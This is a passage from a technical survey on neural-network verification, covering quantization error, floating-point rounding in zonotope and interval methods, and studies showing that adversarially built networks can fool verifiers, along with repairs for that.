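| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The baseline was an earlier method that applies Marabou to two copies of the network and had handled at most 15 ReLUs. Both tools succeeded on a network with seven ReLUs. On the larger networks, the baseline timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples. Its softmax approximation is much coarser, with an error of up to 0.40 for five classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of tracking differences.

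The activity network, which has 561 inputs, was easier to verify than ACAS Xu. TwoSafe proved its properties without any splits, while the symmetric ACAS Xu properties took between 2,838 and 168,798 splits. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier.

A guarantee of this kind can hold vacuously, because the network never reaches the required confidence in the box. TwoSafe found confidently classified inputs for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu results may be vacuous. The guarantee is also "global" only over the chosen box, and in the ACAS Xu box three of the five inputs vary by less than 0.1.

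### Quantization error

Quantization replaces a network's weights and activations with integers of a few bits so that the network can run on small devices. The quantized network rounds each activation to an integer and clamps it to a range from 0 to some maximum. This rounding is part of the network's definition, unlike the floating-point rounding in a verifier's arithmetic.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the difference between the original and the quantized outputs. Its main contribution is a rule that covers rounding and clamping with one line and one error symbol. For an input range of [−4, 4] and a larger maximum, the rule gives an error of 1.2, whereas approximating the two steps one after the other would create two symbols with a combined error of 1.375. A variant with constrained zonotopes adds two inequalities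 for each unstable neuron.

However, Debbas and colleagues do not track the difference between the networks. They propagate the two zonotopes separately, with independent symbols even for the inputs, and subtract them at the output. Their baseline, the symbolic mode of a tool called QEBVerif, does propagate differences from layer to layer. They tested ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits around one input point. The table shows the average width of the error bounds, where a radius of r allows each input to change by r/256:

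| Radius r | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took 0.002 seconds on average, constrained zonotopes 0.382 and QEBVerif 0.564. Subtracting separate zonotopes works well at small radii, where neither output varies much. Debbas and colleagues acknowledge that QEBVerif gives tighter bounds at larger radii. QEBVerif can tighten them further with mixed-integer programming, which this comparison does not include.

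More bits should make the quantization error smaller, and at radius 19 QEBVerif's bounds do shrink as the number of bits increases. The bounds from both kinds of zonotopes, however, change by less than 0.3 percent. At this radius, the zonotope bounds probably reflect how much each output varies over the box and contain little information about the difference between the networks.

Debbas and colleagues also tried sharing the input symbols between the two networks. The average width barely changed, at 361.18 compared with 361.11 for independent symbols. The likely reason, as the one-neuron example suggests, is that the activation steps still introduce separate error symbols, and over six hidden layers these errors can outweigh everything that cancels. The experiment does not test a differential zonotope, which would address those errors directly.

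The coefficients of the rounding symbols in the output could also help locate the sources of the quantization error, much as PyRAT uses coefficients to choose which neuron to split. Debbas and colleagues mention that the error can be decomposed into such noise terms, but they report only total widths and do not attribute the error to particular neurons or layers. Their symbols would not fully separate the sources, because each activation symbol combines the rounding error with the error from approximating the clamp by a line, and the rounding of the weights has no symbol of its own.

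## Rounding errors

Most of the bounds described so far hold only if the verifier computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so most additions and multiplications introduce a small error. These errors arise both when the verifier computes its bounds and when the network runs. Affine arithmetic has accounted for the verifier's rounding errors from the start, but the network's need separate treatment.

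### A new symbol for each step's errors

Interval arithmetic rounds its bounds outward. Stolfi and de Figueiredo warn that it is wrong to round an affine form's noise coefficients away from zero in the same way when other forms contain the same symbol. Doing so widens the form's range, but a coefficient also describes how a quantity moves together with other quantities, and an error in either direction changes that relationship.

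An addition with three significant digits shows the problem. Take

x = 6.42 + 3.57ε₁ and y = 5.84 + 8.16ε₁.

The exact sum z is 12.26 + 11.73ε₁, but neither number fits in three digits. Rounding both away from zero gives 12.3 + 11.8ε₁, whose range, [0.5, 24.1], contains the true range, [0.53, 23.99]. The rounded form can still give wrong results in later operations. If the program subtracts a quantity w with the form 11.8ε₁, the true difference is 12.26 − 0.07ε₁, which lies between 12.19 and 12.33. The rounded form gives exactly 12.3, which excludes nearly every possible value.

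The classical cure is to round each coefficient to the nearest available number and add a new noise symbol for the errors. Here the center becomes 12.3, with an error of 0.04, and the coefficient becomes 11.7, with an error of 0.03. The new form is

z = 12.3 + 11.7ε₁ + 0.07ε₂.

Since no other form contains ε₂, its coefficient can safely be too large. Subtracting w now gives 12.3 − 0.1ε₁ + 0.07ε₂, with range [12.13, 12.47], which contains every true value.

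Programs usually use upper bounds on the individual errors instead of computing them exactly. INTLAB adds the centers and the coefficients in interval arithmetic, stores the midpoints of the resulting intervals and puts the radii into its rounding component. In the example, the intervals are [12.2, 12.3] and [11.7, 11.8]. With only three digits, each stored midpoint must be an endpoint, so each radius is 0.1 and the rounding term is 0.2 instead of 0.07.

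A neural network verifier can collect all the rounding errors of one neuron's weighted sum under a single symbol. This still adds a symbol for every neuron, including the stable ones, so ten layers of 1,000 neurons add 10,000 symbols. Keeping these errors in a box avoids the extra symbols, but this can fail when a calculation reuses its results many times, as it did for the Hénon map.

Rump and Kashiwagi give another example in which separate symbols help. They evaluate x² − 2x at

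x(x + 1)(1/x − 1/(x + 1)),

which always equals 1, so the result should be −1. For inputs around 10,000, they got the narrowest ranges by giving rounding errors their own symbols and using Chebyshev approximations.

### Interval coefficients in DeepZ

To account for rounding, DeepZ replaces the center and every coefficient with an interval, rounds its lower end down and its upper end up, and adds further error values. It does not use a new symbol for rounding. Singh and colleagues say this covers different rounding modes and the fact that floating-point addition is not associative, so the order of the terms can change the sum. On this basis, they describe DeepZ as sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic.

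In the three-digit example, interval coefficients give

z = [12.2, 12.3] + [11.7, 11.8]ε₁.

This is safe even though other forms share ε₁, because the intervals contain the exact coefficients. However, as in Hansen's arithmetic, interval coefficients do not cancel when the program subtracts z from itself:

| Treatment of rounding | z − w | z − z |
|---|---|---|
| Exact result | [12.19, 12.33] | 0 |
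| Coefficients rounded away from zero | 12.3 (unsound) | 0 |
| New symbol | [12.13, 12.47] | 0 |
| Interval coefficients | [12.1, 12.4] | [−0.2, 0.2] |

Neither of the two sound methods, using interval coefficients or adding a new symbol for the rounding error, is always tighter. Interval coefficients double the memory for each coefficient but add no symbols. With a new symbol, the rounding error can cancel later.

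DeepZ also uses intervals for the slope λ and the error μ of its ReLU line. For an input range of [−1, 2], λ is 2/3 and μ is 1/3, so with three digits they become [0.666, 0.667] and [0.333, 0.334]. Single numbers would also work, because any slope between 0 and 1 is sound if the error term is large enough. For a slope of exactly 0.667, μ must be at least 0.3335, so 0.334 is enough. Multiplying the coefficients of the input form by this slope still needs protection against rounding.

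Szász and Bánhelyi implemented both approaches to rounding errors in their affine propagation. One version stores the coefficients as intervals, and the other adds a new error term with every operation, as Stolfi and de Figueiredo recommend. Szász and Bánhelyi do not report separate widths for the two versions, so their comparison of propagation methods does not show which approach works better on networks.

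### Verifiers that leave rounding out

Many verifiers are mathematically sound but compute in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Singh and colleagues point out that Fast-Lin is not sound under floating-point semantics. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism of several other tools. Verifiers based on linear programming rely on solvers without hard guarantees of precision. ReluVal bounds its results with intervals but computes the coefficients of its symbolic expressions in floating point. nnenum's developers deliberately accepted unreliable arithmetic for efficiency.

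More recent work describes a similar situation. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, see a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of state-of-the-art verifiers and their implementations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, knows of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that is sound for floating-point execution and has handled networks of the size he tested. By that count, α,β-CROWN does not guarantee soundness for floating-point execution.

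Rounding errors are easier to ignore than to bound on graphics processors, because the standard matrix routines round to the nearest number and a verifier that needs directed rounding has to supply its own. ERAN's GPUPoly does account for rounding, but in Murray's tests with 32-bit numbers, this left it able to certify almost nothing on four of five image models. Even after Murray modified it to allow for less rounding error than soundness requires, it still lost most of its certificates on three models.

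### Networks that mislead a complete verifier

A complete verifier decides whether a property holds instead of returning "unknown" when its bounds are too loose. Rounding can make that decision wrong. Zombori and colleagues showed this with networks designed so that the verifier's calculation and the network's actual calculation give very different results.

The networks depend on the loss of a small number when a computer adds it to a very large one. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, whereas 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. If the verifier and the network add the same terms in different orders, one of them can lose a term that determines the network's answer. The rounding error then switches the network between two kinds of behavior, rather than causing only a small shift near a decision boundary.

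Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify, which turns verification into a mixed-integer program, with three solvers. They tried 500 values of one design parameter of a network and 17 of another, and checked each time whether a certain input had an adversarial example. It always did, but with every solver MIPVerify reported in all 8,500 cases that it did not. They also tested a disguised version of the network that avoided suspiciously large weights. At the lowest value of the second parameter, MIPVerify was wrong with all three solvers in 92 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the other settings, and at every higher value it was always wrong.

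They also added such a network to an ordinary classifier as a backdoor. The combined network passed verification as the original did, but a certain pattern in the input could trigger different behavior. If an authority certified networks from outside developers, a developer could submit an unsafe network that passes the test.

Zombori and colleagues propose adding a very small random perturbation to the weights as a simple defense against this attack. The perturbation probably works because the attack depends on large terms canceling exactly. However, they expect other numerical attacks to be possible and conclude that exact verification has to model every detail of the network's computation, including the order of additions.

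*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports similar failures. It presents efficient ways to find inputs that prove two verifiers unsound and notes that users have few sound options, especially if they run networks on accelerated hardware.

### The network on paper and the deployed network

Even careful outward rounding only guarantees bounds on the result of exact arithmetic, which Stolfi and de Figueiredo define as a quantity's true value. A deployed network computes a slightly different result, which those bounds may not contain.

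*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier itself uses floating point. It calls a verifier practically sound if its bounds contain the output of the deployed network, whose order of operations may vary from run to run. The paper argues that interval analysis and its variants are theoretically sound but not practically sound.

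A verifier's bounds can enclose the exact sum but miss the deployed network's output if the two add the terms in different orders. Suppose a neuron has to add 1,000, −1,000 and 4, and the computer keeps three significant digits. A verifier that adds them in this order makes no rounding error, so outward rounding changes nothing and its interval is [4, 4]. The deployed network might add 1,000 and 4 first. The result, 1,004, rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

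If the verifier follows the network's order, it gets [1,000, 1,010] after the first addition and [0, 10] after the second. This interval contains both the exact sum and the network's result. Plain interval arithmetic is therefore sound for a deployed network if it repeats the network's operations in the same order and with the same precision. But the order is often unknown. There are 34,459,425 ways to group ten numbers into successive additions, and a neuron in a fully connected layer may add a thousand numbers. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that a neural network computation ran correctly, lists parallel summation, the merging of operations and differences in scheduling among the reasons deployed systems do not always give the same result.

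Zonotopes and linear bounds combine the weights of several layers before computing numerical bounds, so they do not repeat the network's operations even if the order of operations within each neuron is known. Their noise symbols or linear expressions describe the network in exact arithmetic, so the methods need an additional error term for the rounding at each neuron to cover a deployed network.

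Rounding errors depend on the precision of the arithmetic as well as the order of operations. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a 32-bit number has 24, so the relative rounding error is about 500 million times as large in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier that computes in 64-bit arithmetic and accounts only for its own rounding errors therefore widens its bounds far too little for a network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

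*No Soundness in the Real World* tests verifiers with adversarial networks that detect features of their environment, such as the order and precision of operations, and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers it tested were vulnerable, and its conclusion covers interval, polyhedral and zonotope methods. It also argues that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve.

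This verdict is hard to reconcile with the claims made for ERAN. Singh and colleagues added error values because the order of additions can change the result, and Murray still counts ERAN as sound for floating-point execution. The claims can differ because they assume different execution environments. An allowance for reordering protects a network only if it is large enough for the precision and operations the network uses.

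### Ordinary networks and manipulated weights

Murray's experiments help separate the danger for ordinary networks from the danger for manipulated ones. He studied a certifier that proves robustness with Lipschitz constants. It was formally verified and used exact rational numbers, so any wrong certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

An initial search for any two inputs that refuted a certificate found such pairs for all three models tested. The certified radii were tiny in 32-bit arithmetic, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and larger in 16-bit arithmetic, from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. The Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how much a score difference can change, but this safety margin does not rule out wrong certificates.

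At the radii normally used for these models, a search around ordinary test images found no wrong certificates. Rounding errors were very small, and most images passed the check by a wide margin. This suggests that rounding rarely changes the verdict for honestly trained 32-bit networks, although the search could have missed wrong certificates.

The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker controlled the weights. He modified each network so that large terms cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors behind. On MNIST, this barely changed the accuracy, which went from 98.40 to 98.33 percent:

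| Modified model | Certified test images shown to be non-robust | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The counts are lower bounds because the search could miss cases. The certifier could not distinguish the modified networks from the originals because the two were almost the same in exact arithmetic.

### Repairs and their cost

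Murray's own fix bounds the network's rounding error separately. A floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. His certifier therefore uses the Lipschitz constant of the network in exact arithmetic and also computes how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius. The leading score must exceed the others by enough to cover both the change allowed by the constant and the rounding error.

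The same correction could work for the result of a zonotope or linear-bound verifier. If the verifier proves that a score difference is at least 0.2 in exact arithmetic, and rounding changes each of the two scores by at most 0.01, the deployed network's difference is at least 0.18. The verifier needs no new noise symbols for the network's rounding, but the 0.01 bound has to hold for every input in the box.

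A standard bound holds for every order of summation. If a neuron adds n products, its rounding error is at most about n · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. For 1,024 products whose absolute values sum to 100, this gives about 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic, where u = 2⁻²⁴. If the network did all its additions in 16-bit arithmetic, where u = 2⁻¹¹, the bound would be 50 or more. Later layers can enlarge these errors. The bound is very pessimistic when large terms cancel, as they do in the manipulated networks, but the possible error there is still large.

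The extra requirement lowered verified accuracy only slightly on Murray's models, except on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's behavior in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment reduced the allowance and recovered most of that loss. The certifier takes only milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and rejects every certificate that the counterexamples refute. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program used in the experiments is not formally verified.

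Exact rational arithmetic removes the verifier's rounding errors, but it is often slow. Murray found it prohibitively slow for computing the matrix norms needed for the Lipschitz constants of larger networks. Computing the norms in 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error was orders of magnitude faster and still sound. Exact arithmetic in the verifier also does not account for rounding in the network, so the rational certifier still issued wrong certificates.

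Another option is to make the network's computation predictable. Reproducible software fixes the order of operations so that a verifier can follow it, but *TAO* notes that this significantly reduces performance and takes significant engineering effort. In quantized networks that use only integers, the order of additions does not affect a sum unless the additions overflow.

One can also verify the program that runs the network instead of its mathematical description. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind. CBMC solved the most, 375 in its best configuration, but also gave 69 wrong answers. ESBMC gave no wrong answers when run without added models of the mathematical library functions. It solved 162 problems, ran out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211.
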